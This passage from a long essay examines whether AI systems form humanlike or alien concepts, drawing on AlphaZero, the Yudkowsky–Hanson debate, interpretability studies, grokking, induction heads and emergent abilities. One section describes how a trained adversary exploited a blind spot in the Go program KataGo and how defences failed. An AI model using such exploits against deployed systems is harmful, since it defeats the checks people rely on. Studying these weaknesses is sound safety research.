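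One puzzle illustrates the concepts. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which justified the seemingly wasteful detour. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange by piece value, and stand better. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been in a lost position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of four afterwards.

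Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining the two seemed new. The researchers admit that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. Their explanation is that AlphaZero puts less weight on material than human players do, and more on space and active pieces. The concepts are plausibly superhuman, since they guided better play than grandmasters managed alone. But they are closely related to human ones, and the method favoured such concepts because it looked only for simple directions in the network and kept only those that a weaker player could learn from examples.

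### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Go programs that beat every professional can still lack a concept that amateurs have. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo. It beat KataGo in nearly all their games, though human amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo kept rating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. In 2023 a strong amateur learned the trick and beat KataGo repeatedly, without computer help during the games. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

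One likely explanation is that the network's concept of a safe group works for almost every shape that comes up in self-play but not for large rings. A human player can apply the same idea to an unfamiliar shape by checking whether the stones have room to survive. KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, which helped against the original attack. But in 2024, researchers tested that version and two other defences against newly trained attackers, and the attackers still won most of their games. Schut and colleagues note evidence that AlphaZero may also be vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

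KataGo's average results were far above the human range, but it fell below that range in this one respect. A rating can't reveal such a gap, because ordinary opponents never create the positions that would expose it. If an AI scientist had a similar gap, its general record might look excellent until somebody looked for the weakness.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, before these studies existed. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took it as evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind had discarded that knowledge and built a stronger program. On Hanson's view, such accumulated knowledge should have been the main obstacle to rapid progress. Hanson had also expected AI firms to depend on parts from many other firms, but AlphaGo Zero was a simple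 system from one laboratory.

Yudkowsky also stressed that Go programs had gone from never beating professionals to being far superhuman in two years, without improving their own design. He admitted that he had not predicted this and had lost money betting against it. He expected the objection that Go is a closed world, where a program can practise endlessly without collecting facts, and answered that people had played in the same closed world and still needed centuries to develop their skill. If Hanson was now relying on the difficulty of gathering facts about the real world, Yudkowsky said, he should state that assumption clearly, because the consequences would be disastrous if it were false.

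Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But he said that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that in those systems the details matter more than the architecture. His question had always been whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He thought one more tool was hardly evidence about that, though he agreed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

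The later studies weaken Yudkowsky's first point. AlphaZero formed many of the concepts chess players already had, and settled on piece values close to theirs. Human concepts were evidently unnecessary for a machine that could practise on this scale, but many of them were good. His point about a single laboratory also looks weak now. By the time of Jane Street's post, Facebook had trained a comparable Go program on 2,000 graphics chips in little more than a week, and volunteers had trained another over more than a year on donated machines. Rivals copied the method fairly quickly, as Hanson would have expected.

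Yudkowsky's view of what a simple learning procedure can do is better supported. Lenat needed years to develop a vocabulary in which Eurisko could form useful rules, while AlphaZero formed concepts of mobility and king safety without anyone supplying a vocabulary for them. One of Hanson's readers objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than another tool, because it replaced a complicated combination of tools and worked better.

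Another reader proposed settling the matter by seeing whether AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. AlphaGo Zero was only one data point, and a narrow one. The same procedure could learn chess or Go, but a network that had learned Go could not play chess.

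## Image-recognition networks

In a study of AlphaZero, the early layers contained many human chess concepts, while the later layers contained patterns that nobody could explain. Several years earlier, the AI researcher Chris Olah had guessed that networks might go through similar stages as they became more capable, with concepts that were crude at first, then humanlike, and finally alien. Olah worked on networks that recognise objects in photographs, and researchers have since compared hundreds of such networks with people and monkeys.

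People supply an image-recognition network's final categories by labelling its training photographs "dog" or "shovel". But the network forms its own intermediate concepts, called features, to tell the categories apart. Olah's team found, for example, that many networks detect dogs facing left and dogs facing right separately, then combine the two.

### Olah's curve

Evan Hubinger described Olah's idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). The simplest models are easy to understand, since every number in a linear regression has a plain meaning. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on rough substitutes. With more capacity, the concepts become clearer. Olah had found the network InceptionV1 easier to understand than the earlier, less accurate AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until about human level,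 after which the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly foreign to people.

If the curve is right, an AI moving from subhuman to superhuman concepts must pass through a stage in which people understand it fairly well. Its developers could inspect it then, and might even anticipate when it would reach human level because its concepts would be getting clearer.

Olah has since said that he drew the curve for a talk in about 2017 from a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. His observations were informal. Among networks that read handwritten digits, one with no hidden layer was easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer was very hard, and larger ones were perhaps slightly easier. Some networks may be harder to understand for reasons other than the quality of their concepts. They may memorise quirks of their training data, or pack several features into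 the same neurons, which makes each neuron hard to interpret even when the features are clear.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero would lie on the curve. Olah speculated that it must have concepts that Go players lacked. He expected alien concepts to be extremely useful to anyone who absorbed them, but to take more and more effort to absorb. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles may have been learning some of the easier ones. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, found the evidence for a humanlike stage weak. If researchers search widely enough for the image that most strongly activates a neuron, they get a bizarre, unrecognizable image, so they may not know what the neuron represents.

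### One path or many

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had independently reached a view similar to Olah's. He guessed that AI systems up to about ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts people could understand. More capable systems would eventually find better, alien concepts, but by then people could ask the earlier systems for help. Shah admitted that "ten times" was a terrible way to make the idea precise.

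Shah gave a reason in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019. A network with one narrow task can succeed using features that would be useless elsewhere, such as a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A system that has to predict many kinds of things needs concepts that apply widely, such as three-dimensional space, cause and deception, and people already have those. The interviewer asked whether the only path to better descriptions of the world led through the human ones. Shah said yes, but called this an intuition.

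Shah also called the argument quite weak if AI takes off discontinuously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, without extra work to prevent one, at about 10% overall but 70% if takeoff is discontinuous. A developer therefore can't use his humanlike stage to rule out a jump, because he expected the stage to help only if there was no jump.

Donald Hobson objected that Shah was treating concepts as points on a single line, where an AI moving from subhuman to superhuman concepts has to pass through human ones. Specifying a concept takes a lot of information, so concepts probably differ in many ways. As it improved, an AI would at some point have concepts about as useful as human ones, but they need not resemble human ones at all.

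Another reader replied that the world largely determines which concepts are useful. Trees, for example, are a recurring pattern on Earth that even aliens would notice if they paid attention. This is close to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* summarises as the idea that basic features of the world lead almost all kinds of minds to the same concepts. According to the essay, this probably doesn't cover concepts people invent for a purpose, since nobody would think of a piece of wood as a pawn without the game of chess.

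"Betrayal" is a harder case than "tree" because it depends on how human minds work. An AI might therefore share people's simple concepts but not their more abstract ones, which include most of what people value. Shah guessed that early AI systems would have to deal with people and would need the concept of betrayal to do so.

Suppose two systems sort 1,000 animals into dogs and other animals, and every animal has a right answer. If each system gets 70% right, they could disagree about as many as 600 animals. If each gets 99% right, they can disagree about 20 at most. Accurate systems must therefore agree on nearly all their answers, but they can still reach them differently, as when one looks at the muzzle and the other at the leash and the lawn.

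Hobson also pointed out that people lacked the concepts of "entropy" and "inclusive genetic fitness" for most of history, though both are useful, and that there may be many more patterns people have missed. Shah answered that people miss such concepts because they lack data, computing power or some other resource, and that an AI would face the same limits. But it would face them only if it lacked the same resources. An image network may be trained on far more photographs than any child sees, but it can't pick up objects.

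Shah and Hobson disagreed about image networks. Shah thought the networks' strange high-level features were simply bad, and worked only because ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, is so narrow. Hobson proposed comparing them with small children's concepts. If the features are bad only for lack of data or some other resource, small children should have similarly bad concepts. If children's concepts are different, there is more than one path to forming concepts.

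Finally, Hobson imagined a system whose concepts were one-third subhuman, one-third human and one-third superhuman. It would be hard to understand even if concepts did lie on a single scale. If each decision used five concepts at random, about 87% of decisions would involve at least one superhuman concept. The system would also have no single moment at which it overtook people. KataGo, with its blind spot for rings of stones, was already such a mixture.

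### Accuracy and likeness to people

Early measurements suggested that better networks would become more humanlike. In 2013, a year after AlexNet, researchers found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a brain region important for recognising objects. For several years, more accurate networks also matched those neurons better.

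The first large comparison with people found that the trend had reversed. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from an online game in which players had marked the parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures that seemed most important for recognising the object. They calculated which parts mattered most to each of 84 networks and compared these with the parts people had marked. On their scale, 100% meant that a network agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another.

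The most humanlike network, DenseNet121, scored only 38% for agreement with people. Agreement fell among the more accurate networks. The most accurate one labelled 85.8% of pictures correctly but scored 22% for agreement, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks did no better than a single average human map, marking mostly the centre, applied to every picture. People concentrated on animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, while networks relied more on the surroundings. In a second experiment, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. Again, the more accurate networks were less like people in how they used the visible parts.

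Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found the same pattern in monkeys' brains. They tested how well 135 networks predicted inferotemporal neurons' responses to different parts of a picture. A network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted them no better than one with 74.3%, and the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds. The recordings came from only two monkeys, each shown 14 pictures, but public data from other experiments showed a similar decline.

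*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of newer networks. The match with monkey neurons improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then declined as accuracy rose further. Of the networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, from 2023, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

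The rise and fall looks like Olah's curve, but even the best networks were far from humanlike. They explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses and scored 38% for agreement with people. If there were only one path to better concepts, networks should have become much more humanlike before surpassing people.

Networks also didn't have to diverge from people to become more accurate. Fel and colleagues penalized networks during training when their maps of an image's important parts differed from the human ones. One network's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by four points. Networks with the same design could therefore have quite different features at similar accuracy, as one would expect from Hobson's objection.

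None of this proves that the accurate networks had found superhuman concepts. Some relied on watermarks and backgrounds, which help to guess ImageNet's labels but would work poorly for recognising a dog elsewhere. Fel and colleagues thought such shortcuts were as likely as real superhuman skill to be the explanation, especially since many of the labels are wrong. Shah's view that the strange features are just bad ones could therefore explain much of the decline.

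### Do networks converge on one another?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, they represent the world more similarly, even when one learned from images and another from text. If they are right, Hobson's many paths would eventually merge. Using 1,024 captioned pictures, they tested whether pictures that a vision network treated as similar had captions that a language model also treated as similar. The agreement was greater for more capable language models.

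*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of that increase was an artefact. A larger network describes each picture with more numbers, which raises some measures of similarity by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers have more chances to match well by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

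They did this for 204 pairs of networks. One common measure compares the overall arrangement of the items, and its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable networks increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. For example, two networks might both place a spaniel next to a terrier but place a wolf at different distances from them.

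Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the difference. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast isn't simply between local and global similarity. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with collections of up to 15 million items. In the larger collections, a picture's nearest match was closer in both the vision network and the language model, but it was no longer the same item in both.

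That suggests the agreement is only coarse, but the larger test was also much stricter. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 items, but the closest 0.00007% of 15 million. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of agreement at least partly to the stricter test. Similarly, two people might agree that a photograph shows a spaniel on a beach but choose different closest matches from millions of similar pictures.

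Even strong agreement between networks would be weak evidence that the world itself determines their concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that networks may share a spurious correlation instead of representing reality accurately. Most of these networks also learned from photographs people chose to take and captions people wrote. AlphaZero's concept of king safety is better evidence for natural abstractions because AlphaZero trained without any human games.

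### Newer comparisons with people

Recent work has also weakened the evidence from brains. Before comparing a network with neurons, researchers usually fit a formula that converts the network's activity into predicted responses, and a flexible formula can make the wrong network fit well. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested this problem using 4.5 million human judgments about which of several objects was the odd one out. It fitted 20 vision models to these judgments, had each model generate artificial answers, and checked whether the model that produced a set of answers also fit those answers best. The correct model fit best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers.

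*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different networks matched the human visual cortex about equally well. With a fitted formula, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did, so such a test can hardly show which network is more humanlike. Fel and colleagues' comparison of maps is less open to this criticism because it needed no fitted formula. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the decline found in monkeys. Vision networks that performed better on new material resembled one another more, and so did those that matched human brain scans better. The brain studies therefore don't settle whether networks are becoming less humanlike.

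Two experiments from May 2026 give better evidence about Olah's curve. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks to sort images into a few very broad categories. These networks matched people's judgments of visual similarity more closely than every other network tested, including leading large ones. If humanlike concepts were a stage that networks reached by becoming more capable, such an easy task should not have produced the closest match.

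Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people directly whether they could understand networks' features. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted, and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. A score of 50 was chance and 100 was perfect. Other participants described features in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study analysed answers from 377 people about six networks, five of which were of similar size:

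| Network | What it learned from | Click score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Images with category labels | 86 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 3.68 |

The four lower-scoring networks are general-purpose systems. Shah expected breadth to lead networks to human concepts, but people understood these networks' features less well than those of the network trained on category labels. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though it had the lowest click score. A developer who inspected that network might easily believe its concepts were familiar.

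Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between how accurate a network was and how well people understood it, but six networks are too few to rule one out. Most of the correlations were negative. The strongest, between how well people understood a network and its skill at dividing a picture into its parts, was −0.77. Negative correlations would fit the last stretch of Olah's curve, and the researchers suggest that the general-purpose networks may have superhuman features that people can't readily understand.

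A simpler explanation is that many of these features respond to large, scattered areas of a picture, which makes them hard to point to. Features confined to small areas were much easier to understand. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, was among the most capable of the six and scored well above DINOv2. So a feature can be hard to understand without being better than a human concept.

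The newer results support Hobson's objection more than the idea of a single path. How humanlike a network's features are depends heavily on its training, and networks of similar ability can differ a great deal. The evidence for natural abstraction is stronger for broad categories, since capable networks increasingly place the same things near one another. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, people also understood a network better if it grouped things into broad kinds as they did.

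Superhuman accuracy on ImageNet came about 11 years after AlexNet, and anyone could study the many networks in between. This progress was gradual, as the gradualist claim describes, but the networks' features didn't pass through a humanlike stage. A company could therefore improve its products steadily until their performance was superhuman without ever having a system whose concepts its staff understood.

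## Abrupt changes during the training of neural networks

Researchers can study how quickly a network's features form by saving copies of it at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and examining them in order. Comparing finished image networks can't show this. McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's checkpoints and found that many chess concepts became detectable in the network within a short stretch of training. Other researchers have since watched single concepts form in small networks and language models. How sudden the change looked often depended on what they measured.

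### A network that adds on a circle

The best-understood case is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, because it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

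Nobody had given the network the rules of addition, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights how it was finding the answers. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and used trigonometric identities to add the angles. To add *a* and *b*, it scored every possible answer *c* with

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113)

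which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. Here *k* is the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network used five values of *k*, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and combined the results. A single value would not have been reliable. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer gets 5.

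A position on the circle is a concept in the sense used here, because the network formed it without help and it lets the network treat thousands of different sums alike. The concept isn't superhuman, because people have known trigonometry for centuries, though few would use it to add whole numbers.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it each checkpoint contained. They tested how well the network did using only the five components, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. These measures changed smoothly, and they revealed three phases:

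| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric method gradually forms | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises quickly to almost 100% |

The cause seems to have been weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking a network's weights. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so training slowly replaced the table with the trigonometric method. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. With enough training examples, they improved on seen and unseen pairs at the same time, but still sharply.

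The concept therefore took about 8,000 passes to form, while the test score showed almost no sign of it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive measures of such hidden progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, which limits their use to a developer who wants advance warning. Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the jump would come. The problem would be worse with a superhuman concept, because researchers would have to understand the concept before they could watch it form.

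Something similar happens in language models. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studied models with 35 to 130 million parameters on five points of English grammar. The models did well first on examples containing phrases from their training text, and only later on examples with unfamiliar phrases.

### Induction heads

In a language model, an induction head is part of a small circuit that continues repeated patterns. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" next. The circuit needs two attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens (words or parts of words). One head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The other, the induction head, searches for an earlier token that followed "Mrs", finds "Dursley", and copies it.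 The circuit also works on random sequences of tokens, so it applies a general rule rather than recalling common phrases.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has already read in a text, by how much better the model predicted the 500th token than the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction loss, until the models had read about 2.5 billion tokens, and it reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion. This means that, roughly, a model at first gave the correct 500th token at most 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct 50th, and later about 1.5 times.

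Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve. For the large models this took 1% or 2% of the training run, but the amount of text they had read doubled in that time. Some predictions became worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models were worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter".

One-layer transformers can't form the circuit, and they never showed the jump. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed the jump too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning, which is strong evidence that the circuit caused the improvement in small models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found, in a controlled task, that a sudden fall in loss coincided with the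 formation of induction circuits. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had only correlations, from about 15 checkpoints per model.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Grokking and induction heads appear as one network trains, but Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared finished models of different sizes in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, while those with 13 billion or more scored higher.

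In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and no major change of the kind they had proposed, so GPT-3's failure was due to its size rather than its design.

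Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice is correct. When they rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved steadily with model size.

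The effect is much larger for long tasks than in the earlier ten-step example. A system that gets each of 100 steps right with probability *p*, independently of the others, completes the task with probability *p*^100. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same relationship to calculate the longest task that a system can finish half the time, which is about ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*) steps.

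| Reliability per step | Success on 100 steps | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy on each step from 95% to 99.9% turns a system that almost always fails at many-step tasks into one that usually succeeds, even though the gain looks modest on a test of single steps. A small test can make the change look even sharper. On 100 such tasks, the 95% system has about a 55% chance of solving none, so its developers could easily conclude that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same thing with GPT-3. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance at arithmetic.

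Real systems don't fit the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of numbers to look up and add, and found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models were more likely to make mistakes when they could see their earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem. A system that can find and correct its mistakes will also do better than the figures in the table.

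All-or-nothing scoring can therefore explain why a machine suddenly proves long theorems even though its concepts have hardly changed. A developer who had tracked a smoother measure might have predicted the success.

### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Wei and colleagues had already discussed scoring and thought it was at best an incomplete explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for that view. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared each checkpoint's test results with its prediction loss. On a set of four-choice exam questions, every model scored about 25%, the level of guessing, until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then its score began to climb. The threshold was almost the same for Chinese exam questions and mathematical word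 problems.

On the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which varies continuously. Another continuous measure improved somewhat before the threshold, though they argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the answers got better. Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the change is closer to a bend in the curve than a jump. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the scoring explanation also fails for other tasks, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

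Luck can also affect whether and when a jump appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of the same network on addition, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. When tested on longer numbers than they had trained on, the copies tended to do either well or badly, with few in between. Suppose two copies in ten succeed at one network size and eight in ten at the next. The chance of success rises fairly smoothly with size, but a company that trains one model of each size will probably see a jump. The jump could also come much earlier than expected, or not at all.

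Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness within training runs. They used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten starting points for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In a typical run, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times for different starting points, and it came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the task.

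The researchers also traced the jump to several attention heads that began, at that point, to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a later checkpoint into the one just before the jump, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether an apparent jump still appears under a different score and whether some mechanism in the model accounts for it. These results pass both tests fairly well.

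The Pythia results don't show exactly how sudden the change was. The later checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, and a rise in probability from 0.01% to 1% would look flat on an ordinary graph even though it is a hundredfold improvement. But in the same study, the loss of small transformers trained on artificial puzzles stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. Unlike in grokking, this happened on the training data too, so the networks were not just discarding memorised answers. The Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary, so it is unclear whether more sophisticated concepts are also learned this way.

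### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

Apart from the induction bump, a language model's loss usually falls smoothly, even if single abilities appear abruptly. To explain this, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a model's knowledge consists of many separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, a skill or a concept. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and the model learns the most useful ones first.

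Suppose the *k*th most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/*k*^(α + 1), and that each quantum improves those predictions by the same amount. After a model has learned the first *n* quanta, its loss exceeds the minimum it could reach by an amount proportional to 1/*n*^α. This is a smooth power law, the kind of curve researchers observe as models grow. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 in the Pythia models. With that value, the 1,000th quantum would help with only about one prediction in 22,000, so learning it suddenly would hardly affect the average loss. Doubling the number of quanta would remove about 6% of the loss above the minimum.

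They tested the idea on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network received a string of 100 zeros and ones and had to determine whether three particular positions contained an odd number of ones. It had to discover which three positions mattered, out of 161,700 possible combinations. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. On each subtask, the network made little progress for a while and then improved quickly, but the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

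On real text, Pythia's predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes, not all at once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that each of these predictions depends on several quanta. That is plausible, but a single skill that improved gradually would produce much the same pattern. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar model from assumptions about the data and concludes that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, not one at a time.

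Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden gains hidden by a smooth loss curve. They trained a small network to add three-digit numbers, separated the changes in its loss by example and by the direction in which its weights were moving, and grouped the examples that improved together. One group consisted mostly of digits that required carrying a 1 from the previous column. Nobody had specified carrying in advance, and grouping the ordinary loss curves did not find it. In a network trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical constructions. Kangaslahti and colleagues think a sudden gain suggests a naturally discrete concept, which a network either has or doesn't.

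Some concepts seem to form differently. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed features as language models trained and found that some first detected particular word fragments and later detected abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after the models' accuracy had levelled off. A concept can therefore become more general without any change in the test score.

Under the quantization model, sudden learning is compatible with the gradualist claim. A product that gains thousands of small concepts, each in an instant, will seem to its users to improve steadily. But the average is smooth only because no single concept matters very much. That is an assumption of the model, so the model can't rule out that a network could suddenly learn a more important concept than any seen so far.

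### One new concept or a greater power to form them

No one has shown that the network that learned modular addition became better at learning anything else. The training procedure that produced its concept was the same before and after the jump. A system that needs 10,000 examples to form each new concept might form one very suddenly and still need 10,000 for the next. If its ability to form concepts rose suddenly, it would soon need only 100 examples per concept, in many subjects at once. Hardly any of the experiments on abrupt learning measure whether the number of examples needed for new concepts falls in this way.

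The quantization model resembles Hanson's view of how insights vary in size. In the model's simple form, learning one quantum doesn't make the next any easier, so there is no feedback loop. But real concepts sometimes depend on earlier ones. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite examples from grammar, and AlphaZero's openings are probably another example. If hundreds of concepts all depended on the same missing one, a network could learn them all in quick succession once it had learned that one.

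Induction heads are the closest thing in these experiments to the compact, general algorithm that Yudkowsky's view suggests. A simple rule formed quickly and made models better at learning from any text. However, the in-context learning score then stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and models of very different sizes reached the same level. Olsson and colleagues caution that the constant score may hide later improvements, because the models also became better at predicting the 50th token. Even so, learning this way doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can't use what it learned in its next conversation unless someone supplies the text again.

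Experiments by Baherwani and colleagues suggest what a larger jump might require. In one puzzle, networks had to predict a row of coloured cells from earlier rows. With 512 cells in a row, they made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers steered the networks' attention toward the relevant cells, they began to learn after about 100 steps. Nearly all the difficulty was in finding the relevant cells. A general method for finding what is relevant might speed up the formation of many concepts at once, but the study did not find one. An alternative design learned one kind of puzzle about ten times faster than a transformer but was worse at the other.

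A jump might also come without any such discovery. To form a useful concept in mathematics, a system may have to notice a pattern, define it, test it on examples and prove something with it, and a mistake at any stage can ruin the attempt. If this takes 100 steps, the chances of success at each step multiply, so steady gains in reliability could take a system from almost never forming such concepts to doing so routinely. Developers could predict this by measuring each step separately, but nobody yet knows what all the steps are.

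## AI in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the easiest subject in which to date a jump in AI ability, because mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and software can check proofs without anyone reading them. Between May and November 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of these problems, including the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis. It is much harder to tell whether the systems formed new concepts, because neither the lists nor the software records which ideas in a proof are new.

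### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to that summer, although Olympiad problems have known answers and research problems don't. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, did not think the result meant AI was close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years (quoted in Willison 2025). In January 2026 Litt told the research group Epoch AI that Olympiad problems were still a good baseline for what AI could solve, though AI had also helped to settle a few open questions.

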